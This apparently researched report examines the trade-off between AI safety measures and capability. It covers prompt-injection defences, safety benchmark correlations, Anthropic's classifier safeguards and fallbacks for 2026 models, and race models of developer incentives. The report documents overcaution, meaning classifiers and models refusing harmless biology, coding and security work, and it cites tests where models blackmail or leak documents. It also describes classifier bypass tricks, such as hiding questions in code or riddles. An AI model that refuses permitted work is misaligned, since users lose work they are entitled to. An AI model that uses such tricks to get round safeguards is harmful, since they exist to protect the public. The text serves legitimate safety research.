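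They argue that a model can learn to recognise dangerous chatbot output because the danger is in the text. But whether an agent should delete an account depends on what its user has authorised, which may not appear in anything the model reads. When it doesn't, training teaches the model to look for surface signs of an attack, such as particular words. The model then refuses harmless tasks that contain those signs and obeys attacks that don't.

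Li and Zhao open with the example of an agent that reads a planted request to delete a user's account as part of a test. They write that the base model refuses, while the defended model carries out the deletion in 78% of such attacks. The 78% comes from their earlier paper, *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026), where the evidence is weaker than the example suggests. In that paper, 78% is the share of prompts in one category that a version of Llama-3-8B failed to refuse after training with a method called StruQ. The base model failed to refuse 22%.

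The test also scored refusals rather than deletions. StruQ trains a model to ignore instructions in outside text and continue with the user's task, but the test would have failed a model that did this, because it had not refused. Li and Zhao built their set of 350 prompts partly around cases that a base model refuses and a defended one obeys, so the set can show that these cases exist but not how common they are.

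Their full results are mixed:

| Base model and training method | Attack prompts refused, before → after | Harmless prompts refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, StruQ | 82.7% → 37.4% | 0% → 70.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, SecAlign | 82.7% → 26.7% | 0% → 24.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta SecAlign | 79.6% → 68.0% | 0.6% → 0.2% |
| Mistral-7B, StruQ | 12.8% → 18.0% | 0% → 54.5% |
| Mistral-7B, SecAlign | 12.8% → 6.6% | 0% → 36.1% |

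Refusals of attacks fell in four of the five cases, by far the most in the two versions of Llama-3-8B. Meta SecAlign, an official defence from Llama's developer, reduced them much less. With Mistral, StruQ slightly increased refusals of attacks, but the model also refused more than half of the harmless prompts.

The same paper reports heavy losses on AgentDojo's tasks. Almost all of the base models' first actions were valid, compared with 23% to 24% after StruQ and about 53% after SecAlign. Meta SecAlign reached 95%. The paper's "completion rates" are less reliable. In every row, completed tasks and tasks that ran out of steps add up to 100%, so "completed" seems to mean only that the agent stopped in time. Llama-3-8B scores 86.6% on this measure, while the much larger Llama 3 70B scored 34.5% in AgentDojo, where a program checked the work. There is still independent support for a real loss.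 Shi and colleagues left SecAlign out of their comparison because it did poorly on AgentDojo even without attacks.

Defences have also backfired in other studies. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) reports that several defences made agents more likely to follow injected instructions, apparently by distracting them. In AutoDojo's results, Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out 0.3% of the fixed attacks (about 1) without a defence and 2.8% (about 11) with a filter called ProtectAI. These counts are small, but one possible reason for the increase is that the filter deleted the most suspicious sentences and left the rest of the attack looking harmless.

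So some defences probably make some agents less safe, and a developer should compare every defended agent with the undefended one. Li and Zhao make the stronger claim that no training on inputs and outputs can make an agent's actions safe. Results from newer models make this doubtful. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly all of the adapted attacks with no added defence, most likely because of its developer's training, and still completed more tasks than GPT-4o-mini, on which half of the attacks succeeded. However, resisting injections is only part of what Li and Zhao mean by safe actions, since an agent can also exceed its user's permission when nobody is attacking it.

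Li and Zhao propose enforcing permissions outside the model instead, which they expect to recover the capability lost in training. In AutoDojo, the defences that restrict what an agent can do held up best against adapted attacks. But with Progent, one of the systems Li and Zhao cite as the right approach, GPT-4o-mini completed only 4 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks.

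## Comparisons across many models: do safer models score higher?

Most of the experiments so far changed one model or agent and measured it again. Outsiders can rarely do this with a leading company's model, but they can test dozens of finished models for both capability and safety, and check whether models that do well on one also do well on the other.

Most of these studies report Spearman's rank correlation, written *ρ*. Researchers rank the *n* models on each measure and take the difference *d* between each model's two ranks. If no models tie:

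*ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))*

The result is +1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested 26 open chat models with half a billion to 180 billion parameters. They measured capability with 12 benchmarks in areas such as maths, medicine and common sense. After putting the scores on a common scale, they found the weighted sum that varied most between models (the first principal component). This sum captured 71% of the variation between models, so they used it as a capability score.

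They then correlated it with a long list of safety scores, arranged so that higher always means safer. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | +0.79 |
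| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | +0.33 |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Not pursuing gain at others' expense in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.89 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so by this measure ETHICS and TruthfulQA are hard to tell apart from capability benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks Ren and colleagues studied correlated strongly with capability. A company could raise its scores on these benchmarks just by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

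The way a test is scored can decide the result. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's confidence and whether its answer was right. Lower is better, and it has two parts:

*Brier score = calibration error + average of a(1 − a)*

Here *a* is the share of answers at a given confidence level that are right. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time has no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.09. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is just as well calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, good Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for calibration error alone.

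The negative correlations also need careful interpretation. Safety scores on WMDP were bound to fall as capability rose, because the test scores models as less safe the more they know, and more capable models know more. On jailbreaks, the correlation was much more negative for pretrained models (−0.62 to −0.79) than for chat models (−0.28 to −0.43). One likely reason is that weak pretrained models can't write usable instructions for a crime, which the test counts as a failed attack.

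*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tried to measure honesty separately from knowledge by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states without pressure. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of +0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

Even a high positive correlation between safety and capability scores is weak evidence for a negative alignment tax, meaning that safety interventions improve capability. The correlation could also arise because greater capability makes models safer, as it would if larger models repeat fewer misconceptions.

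### Safety tests that disagree

The answer also depends on which safety test researchers choose. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Capability benchmarks mostly ranked the models in a similar order, but the correlation between two tests of refusal, or between two tests of bias, was often near zero or negative. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to one another, and the relationship with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

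In one question from BBQ, a bias test, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracks reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks, and that companies often report no other bias result for a new model.

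They also found that models which refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones, a drawback that maths and science scores don't measure.

### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

In July 2026, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether a company choosing a model for an agent could rely on a single safety score. They tested up to 22 models that nine developers had released in 2024 and 2025. Their measure of capability was the average of MMLU and GPQA scores, put on a common scale. Three safety benchmarks covered most of the models:

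- R-Judge asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe.
- InjecAgent tests resistance to prompt injection.
- AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks with several steps.

The same 18 models ranked very differently on AgentHarm, R-Judge and InjecAgent. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least capable, came out safest on AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. On R-Judge, the same model recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. On InjecAgent, it gave a usable output in only 116 of 300 cases. It resisted 12% of attacks if the unusable outputs count as successful attacks, and 74% if they count as safe.

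Small samples can also mislead. In their first seven models, Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm scores and recognising harmless records on R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

The study then checked whether safer models completed more simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. Capability correlated with success at +0.60. After adjusting for capability, the safety scores had little relation to success, with correlations of −0.09 for recognising harmless records on R-Judge, +0.16 for InjecAgent and −0.23 for AgentHarm. But with about 20 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or stronger, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

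Two further tests measured safety more directly. One put each model in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone or leak documents. The other made 50 forbidden requests using three standard jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues later extended both to about 40 models from 12 developers, with these correlations between capability and safety:

| Models compared | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
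|---|---|---|
| Original 21 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| Expanded set of 40 or 41 | −0.16 | +0.34 |
| Within each developer, on average | −0.14 | +0.26 |

Only the +0.34 is distinguishable from zero, and barely, since its 95% interval runs from +0.03 to +0.60. The changes between the original and expanded sets could also be due to chance.

The averages within developers are close to zero partly because they combine opposite results. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the more capable models were safer on both tests, with correlations from +0.59 to +0.71. At Google and Meta, they were less safe on both. Qwen's correlations were −0.90 on blackmail and leaks but +0.80 on jailbreaks. Mistral's were −1.00 and −0.40, but with only four models, a perfectly reversed ranking would occur by chance one time in 24.

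Differences between developers were much larger. OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had similar capability scores, but they avoided blackmail and leaks in 99%, 70% and 19% of decisions, respectively. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for about 34% of the remaining variation in this test and 57% in the jailbreak test. This suggests that safety depends a good deal on developers' choices, although MMLU and GPQA may miss differences in how well the models act as agents.

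Developers' safety rankings also vary between tests. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were close to the top of the jailbreak test, with DeepSeek-V3 far below. In *ELBench* (2026), which tests models for use in education, Chinese general-purpose models led on safety and all three American models were in the bottom four of nine. The correlation between safety and general capability in *ELBench* was −0.35, based on even fewer models than in the audit.

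### Incoherent answers

Safety scores can also be misleading when a model has lost the ability to answer properly. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small chat models on ordinary tasks such as school maths, then asked them 1,840 harmful questions. After training on multiple-choice science questions, which have one-letter answers, some models answered the harmful questions with a single letter too.

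The safety classifier marked many of the one-letter replies as unsafe, although they could not help anyone commit a crime. The measured rate of harmful answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 27% to 49%, and its accuracy on the science questions rose from 78% to 87%. A company that checked only these two scores would have concluded that the model had become more capable and more dangerous. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to another language model, alongside safety scores. High perplexity is a sign that the answers may be nonsense.

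The classifier counted lost ability as lost safety. AgentHarm can produce the opposite error, because an agent that isn't capable enough to finish a harmful task gets a good score. Researchers therefore need to know whether a model can still do ordinary work before interpreting its safety score.

The same study tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts low-rank updates to preserve a model's earlier safety training. Compared with ordinary low-rank training, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 6 points higher in maths and gave slightly fewer harmful answers. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science scored 2 points lower, and its harmful answers rose from 5.7% to 9.7%. The first result alone would suggest a negative tax, while the second would suggest that SafeLoRA reduces both accuracy and safety.

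### Why a correlation can't measure the tax

Suppose two developers each release two models, one with light safety training and one with heavy. In this invented example, one developer has much more money:

| Model | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Rich developer, light safety training | 80 | 70 |
| Rich developer, heavy safety training | 77 | 90 |
| Poor developer, light safety training | 60 | 30 |
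| Poor developer, heavy safety training | 57 | 50 |

Heavier safety training lowers capability by 3 points at both companies. But the correlation between safety and capability across all four models is +0.6, because the rich developer can afford more of both. Someone who saw only the four pairs of scores might conclude that safety training improves capability.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) gives a real example of a correlation that comes from group averages. Across ten models tested in ten languages, higher scores on a knowledge test went with fewer successful attacks, with a correlation of −0.47. After the researchers subtracted the averages for each model and each language, the correlation shrank to −0.03. Some models and languages did better on both measures, but a model that scored unusually well on the knowledge test in one language was no harder to attack in that language.

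A correlation of zero doesn't rule out a tax either. If safety training lowered every model's capability score by exactly 3 points, the capability ranking would stay the same, and so would *ρ*. These comparisons of released models don't include versions without safety training, so they can't show how each model would have scored without it. They also measure only how safely each model behaved after safety training, not how much of that training it had.

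Ren and colleagues' comparison of 63 adversarially trained image classifiers is closer to a proper test. They found a correlation of −0.42 between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. Many of the classifiers share an architecture and differ only in the attack budget used in training, so the result probably reflects the trade-off from adversarial training itself.

### What would show that safety and capability complement each other

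The best evidence would come from more experiments like the one by Yoon and colleagues, which trained a small Qwen model with and without safety examples. Safety and capability would complement each other if the safety-trained model did better on both. The safety test would need to avoid rewarding knowledge, and the capability measure would need to count refusals of harmless requests. The result would be more convincing if it held for several developers and model sizes, and if more safety training brought larger gains up to some point.

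Released models could also provide evidence, though weaker, if companies disclosed how much safety training each one had. Researchers could then compare models of similar size and age from the same company. The positive correlations at Anthropic and OpenAI don't meet this standard, because a company's newer models usually benefit from more computing, better data and more safety research.

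## Safeguards in deployed products: refusals, delay and computing cost

Putting a safety classifier in front of a model leaves the model's skills intact, but some users get refusals, weaker answers or higher bills. The classifier scores each request or answer for how likely it is to be dangerous and blocks those that score above a threshold the company chooses. The number of users affected depends largely on that threshold.

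### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a product receives 100,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. With invented figures, three thresholds might work like this:

| Block scores above | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 5,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 stops one more dangerous request but also blocks 4,600 more harmless ones. This is worthwhile if one dangerous answer does more harm than 4,600 needless refusals. It almost certainly is worthwhile for help with a biological weapon, but it isn't for a stink bomb recipe.

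A company can also send blocked requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. If the weaker model's answers are 80% as useful, a false positive does a fifth as much harm as a refusal. The lower threshold is then worth using if a dangerous answer does more harm than 920 refusals, so a company with a good fallback has reason to block more requests.

A better classifier can catch more dangerous requests without blocking more harmless ones, but this is hard when the same knowledge serves both defence and attack. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from medicine. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, isolated toxic components of snake venom. In cybersecurity, companies hire people to test their networks by breaking into them. These people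 may ask a model exactly what a criminal would ask, and a classifier that sees only the text can't tell the two requests apart.

### How classifiers became cheaper

In January 2025, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described how Anthropic builds its classifiers:

1. Staff write a list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution. The one for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids purifying restricted chemicals.
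2. A language model writes requests and answers of both kinds. It also translates them, rewords them and wraps them in known jailbreaks.
3. The developers train one classifier to check requests and another to check answers.

The second classifier reads each answer as the model writes it. After every word or part of a word, the classifier estimates the chance that the finished answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer once the estimate passes the threshold.

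Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of their classifiers and offered them up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this version refused many more requests than later ones. An improved version raised the share of real Claude traffic refused by only 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to answer by 23.7%. It stopped over 95% of jailbreaks in an automated test, compared with 14% without classifiers, but the invited attackers had tested the early version, not this one.

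Attackers later found they could get round this design by scattering a forbidden question through computer code or asking for the answer as a riddle. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that such tricks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on the science test GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one trick and to 49% with another.

Their remedy was a classifier that reads each answer together with the request. It used about 50% more computing than the older pair. To reduce this, they had a less compute-intensive classifier read everything and pass only the suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the total, to a more intensive one. In the final version, the first classifier is a linear probe, which needs almost no extra computing because it takes a weighted sum of signals that the guarded model has already computed.

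The final system uses 40 times less computing than the compute-heavy single classifier, and so about 27 times less than the older pair. If the older pair added 23.7% to computing, the final system would add about 1%. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests.

The evidence on security is less precise. Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 serious breaches in 695,000 attempts against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the single classifier, a difference that could be due to chance. No one completely broke the final system in over 1,700 hours of testing. Experts working outside the paid programme had broken an intermediate version, but they needed automated tools and much effort. Engineering still probably reduced both refusals and computing cost without weakening the defence.

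These classifiers screened only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier that has to cover most of biology or cybersecurity will block far more, even if it uses little compute.

### Claude Fable 5, June to November 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected security organisations while it worked on stronger safeguards. On June 9, it released the next model, Claude Mythos 5, to the same organisations, and a version of that model with stricter classifiers, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

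That average covered large differences between users, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* uses the question "What is protein?" to show how strict the filters were. The launch looked very different to people who worked on other subjects. Fortune (2026) quoted Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies AI, as saying that Fable 5 was considerably better than basically every other public model.

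Anthropic had also planned to give weaker help with developing advanced language models, without telling the user. The software developer Simon Willison reported that after an outcry, the company apologised and made these fallbacks visible. Had the safeguards stayed hidden, neither users nor testers could have told which results came from the full model.

On June 12 the US government put export controls on the models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, and that weaker models could find the same software flaws. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests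 more often. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

Mercor, a company that tests AI on professional tasks, ran Fable 5 before and after the suspension. Its score on debugging with the kind of data live software produces fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. Its score on another kind of software task fell by only 2 points, and its score on a test of agents' office work hardly changed. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), reports that the model's weights were the same throughout. The timing and the type of task both fit Anthropic's warning about the new classifier, so the classifier probably caused most of the loss.

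In early August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and school biology. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

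Such a reduction can come from a more accurate classifier or from a higher threshold, which also lets more dangerous requests through. Anthropic described the new classifier as better at telling harmless requests from risky ones, and checked that it still generally caught the risky ones. But the announcement doesn't give the share of dangerous requests that the old and new classifiers each missed. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much safety, if any, the company gave up.

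Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the new cybersecurity safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests, and that programmers using its Claude Code tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of this reduction came from a policy change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, but not to write programs that exploit them. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also lists 85% fewer interventions on biology questions, but that reduction came from the August change.

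LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, found that Fable 5.1 still refused harmless tasks as well as dangerous ones, often after it had begun the analysis. It had typically run four commands before refusing. This is one vendor's test, but it shows that late refusals also waste the work already done, which refusal rates don't measure.

### What independent testers found

When Fable 5 declined a task, testers could either let Opus 4.8 answer, as Anthropic's own apps do automatically, or count the task as a failure. Counting it as a failure matches what happens to developers who connect to Fable 5 directly and haven't set up a fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports Fable 5's scores under both methods, as measured by the testing company Vals AI. The last row below comes from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

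| Test | Fallback answers count | Refused tasks count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |

The safeguards hardly affected Fable 5's result on the Vals Index, which covers economically useful work, because little of that work set off the classifiers. On GPQA Diamond, they moved the model from second place to 94th. Neither GPQA result measures how much science Fable 5 knows, because the second-place result includes many answers from Opus 4.8 and the 94th-place result counts blocked questions as wrong answers.

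On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, the fallback models helped with 23 of 267 attempts. The difference between the two scores equals 16 attempts, so about 16 of the 23 succeeded. Switching to the fallback models therefore caused at most seven failures, and perhaps fewer, since Fable 5.1 might have failed some of those attempts too.

The effect of a switch depends on which model takes over. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from The Batch, reports that Opus 5 scored 61 on an index of nine evaluations by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Fable 5 with its fallback scored 60. A user whom the classifier mistakenly switches to Opus 5 may hardly notice. In cybersecurity, however, the fallback was still the older Opus 4.8.

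Fallback rates vary as much as the scores. Anthropic's figure of under 5% is a share of sessions. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in an earlier version of its index, mostly on science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the safeguards intervened in about 35% of tasks. These rates can all be right, because the tests contain different amounts of science and longer tasks give the classifiers more chances to flag something.

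Agents' Last Exam also shows that the effect of a switch on performance is hard to measure. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on tasks that Opus 4.8 took over. This 5-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of the safeguards, because the two groups contain different tasks. The classifiers diverted tasks that looked like biology or cybersecurity, which may be harder or easier than the rest. Fable 5 had also done part of the work on some of them before the switch. A fair test would give the diverted tasks to Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, but outside testers had no access to it.

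OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% in the comparison with Fable 5's undiverted tasks and 24.0% in the comparison that included the diverted ones. If those figures cover the same groups of tasks as Fable 5's, the diverted tasks were no harder for GPT-5.5 than the rest. That makes it more likely that the switch itself hurt Fable 5's results, though the diverted tasks could still have been harder for Fable 5.

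The overall score for Fable 5 doesn't quite add up. If Opus 4.8 took over on 35% of tasks, the combined pass rate should be:

*0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6% = 21.0%*

The reported figure of 22.0% would require a diverted share of about 15%. The article does not explain how the testers calculated it. They may have counted refusals and diverted tasks differently, or left some tasks out. Fable 5 is behind GPT-5.5 with either figure, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely on a difference of a point or two.

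Anthropic published the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, but on another test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. In a footnote quoted by paddo, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" intervened. According to paddo, none of the 66 tasks was about cybersecurity, so the whole loss came from false positives. The size of the loss is uncertain, because the gap amounts to three or four tasks and each score has a standard error of about 2 points. The newer safeguards may also lower scores less.

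Fallbacks can also make a product slightly less safe. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model with its fallbacks measured a little less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. In one set of simulated attacks, every success came through a fallback model, and none came from the 2,826 answers that Fable 5.1 gave itself. This second result is weaker evidence, because the classifiers had sent the most suspicious requests to the fallback, and Fable 5.1 might have failed on some of those too.

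Safeguards also cause losses that don't appear in any score. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers also read files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger them. After a switch, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user changes it back. To discourage people from probing the safeguards, Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything. It kept all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to look for misuse, which led the ARC Prize Foundation to withhold its private test questions and publish no verified score. With Fable 5.1, eligible customers could again use the model without this retention.

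### What security professionals lost

Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, describes what happened after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. When Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with their usual commercial model, it refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run themselves, delayed their response. Bianco, who writes for Cisco's security group Talos, calls this friction a safety penalty and points out that attackers don't face it, because they can choose models that don't refuse.

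This is one incident, retold by a company that sells security products, and Bianco does not name the model that refused. Other complaints rest on even weaker evidence. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, and so has an interest in customers using several, told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, quoted by paddo, claimed to be in Anthropic's programme for vetted security workers and still found Fable unusable for building systems that detect attacks. These accounts show how safeguards can lead professionals to lose time or change models, but not how many have done so.

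A more accurate classifier would help only some of the professionals whose requests are blocked. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It intends to allow benign work, such as analysing logs, responding to incidents and working out how malware works, so if Fable 5 refuses a request like Hugging Face's, that is a false positive. It also allows many low-risk requests that lean towards defence, but blocks a large fraction as a precaution. It deliberately blocks testing a network by attacking it and writing exploits, even though security staff do both every day. It prohibits the last category, which includes ransomware, outright. A hired tester differs from a criminal in having permission, and Anthropic said it would keep blocking testers' work until it could limit access to people it knew were legitimate.

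Companies have therefore begun to check customers instead of requests. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved security workers models with lighter cybersecurity safeguards. In September it covered only Opus and Sonnet models, with Mythos due to follow. A Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved biologists Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research. Anthropic had expanded both programmes by the time it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI has a similar scheme for biology. According to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI's standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers, and the company offers less restricted models to selected institutions after reviewing their biosafety and security controls.

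Verified users can recover most of the lost performance, but verification takes time and favours established organisations. In September, Mythos 5.1 was open only to some organisations in the United States. OpenAI's scheme requires an existing service agreement. A small firm that discovers an intruder at night can't wait for approval, so it has to apply beforehand or keep another model ready.

Bianco recommends the second course, advising security teams to record how often their model refuses and to keep an alternative that won't. An open model may be good enough to read server logs even if it is weaker than Fable. Switching also has a drawback for safety, because a defender who moves to a model without safeguards no longer benefits from Anthropic's monitoring, and the classifier that caused the switch has prevented no harm.

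### Wide margins or a later release

Anthropic describes its wide blocking as a safety margin. It sets the classifier's threshold low enough to block many requests that are probably harmless, because missing one dangerous request could be catastrophic. The margin also protects against jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier reaches the harmless requests inside the margin first and has to go further to reach anything dangerous. Anthropic described the bypass in June this way.

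The reasoning is sound if the model can do harm that other tools can't. Anthropic applies this test to software flaws, aiming to block only the discovery of flaws that widely available models would miss. By the same logic, the margin should shrink as other models catch up. Bianco claims that open models have already closed most of the gap in reasoning. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5 was much better than Opus 4.8 at writing exploits, which suggests that, at least in June, it could still do harm that other tools couldn't.

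Anthropic says the alternative to blocking almost all biology was a later release. It estimates that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. The August classifier arrived about two months after the launch. People in other fields had the model for about 40 days of that time, and would have had it throughout without the nineteen-day suspension. Biologists got answers from Opus 4.8, which they would have been using anyway. Compared with waiting until August, the early release left most users better off and biologists roughly where they were.

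An early release also exposes the public to whatever the safeguards miss, and a delay would have postponed both that risk and the benefits. Instead of delaying, Anthropic could perhaps have given verified biologists access from the first day, or doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the cybersecurity safeguards sooner than it did, which was in the month before the launch. But the company used real customer traffic to find false positives, so fixing the model might have taken longer if the release had been delayed.

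## What the costs and gains do to developers' incentives

When Anthropic decided how much Fable 5 should block and how soon to release it, other companies were competing for the same customers. Under such competition, a safeguard that slightly lowers a model's performance can lose a company a lot of business. Most of what researchers have worked out about this pressure comes from mathematical models. The rest comes from one laboratory experiment and a little evidence from what companies have done.

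### A race in which safety slows a team down

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out one of the simplest models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability *c* between 0 and *μ*. The team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and the highest score wins:

*score = c − s*

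The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and all *n* teams have chosen the same *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But its AI also becomes more dangerous, which matters only if it wins, so this costs ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

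*s = μ / (en)*

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 50% and five teams choose 20%, so adding three rivals raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level, up to the maximum.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams choose complete safety if neither knows its own or the other's capability. The chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each also knows the other's. A leading team that can see a rival is close cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

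### When safety helps a team win

The minus sign in the score represents an alignment tax. If the size of the tax is *k*, the score becomes *c* − *ks*, and the same reasoning gives *s* = *μ*/(*ken*). Halving the tax therefore doubles the safety that teams choose, up to the maximum. If *k* is zero or negative, cutting safety no longer helps a team win, so every team chooses complete safety without any agreement or law.

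Few real measures keep helping however far a developer takes them. Suppose instead that safety raises the score at first and lowers it later, so that the score is *c* + *s* − *s*². The most competitive safety level is then 50%. With *μ* and *e* still equal to 1, teams choose these levels:

| Effect of safety on the score | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers it, as in the original model | 50% | 20% |
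| Lowers it half as much | 100% | 40% |
| Raises it up to 50% safety, then lowers it | 81% | 65% |
| Always raises it | 100% | 100% |

In the third row, teams go beyond 50% only because a disaster would ruin their own project. As the number of rivals grows, their choice falls back towards 50%. So competition will make developers adopt a safety measure as long as it improves the product, but when competition is fierce they will do little more, even if the public would benefit.

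Armstrong and colleagues suggested steering research towards kinds of AI for which skimping on safety brings little advantage. The later argument for reducing the alignment tax is similar. But their model assumes that developers choose only once and that a single developer wins, whereas AI companies release new models every few weeks and share a market.

### When cheaper computing makes AI safer

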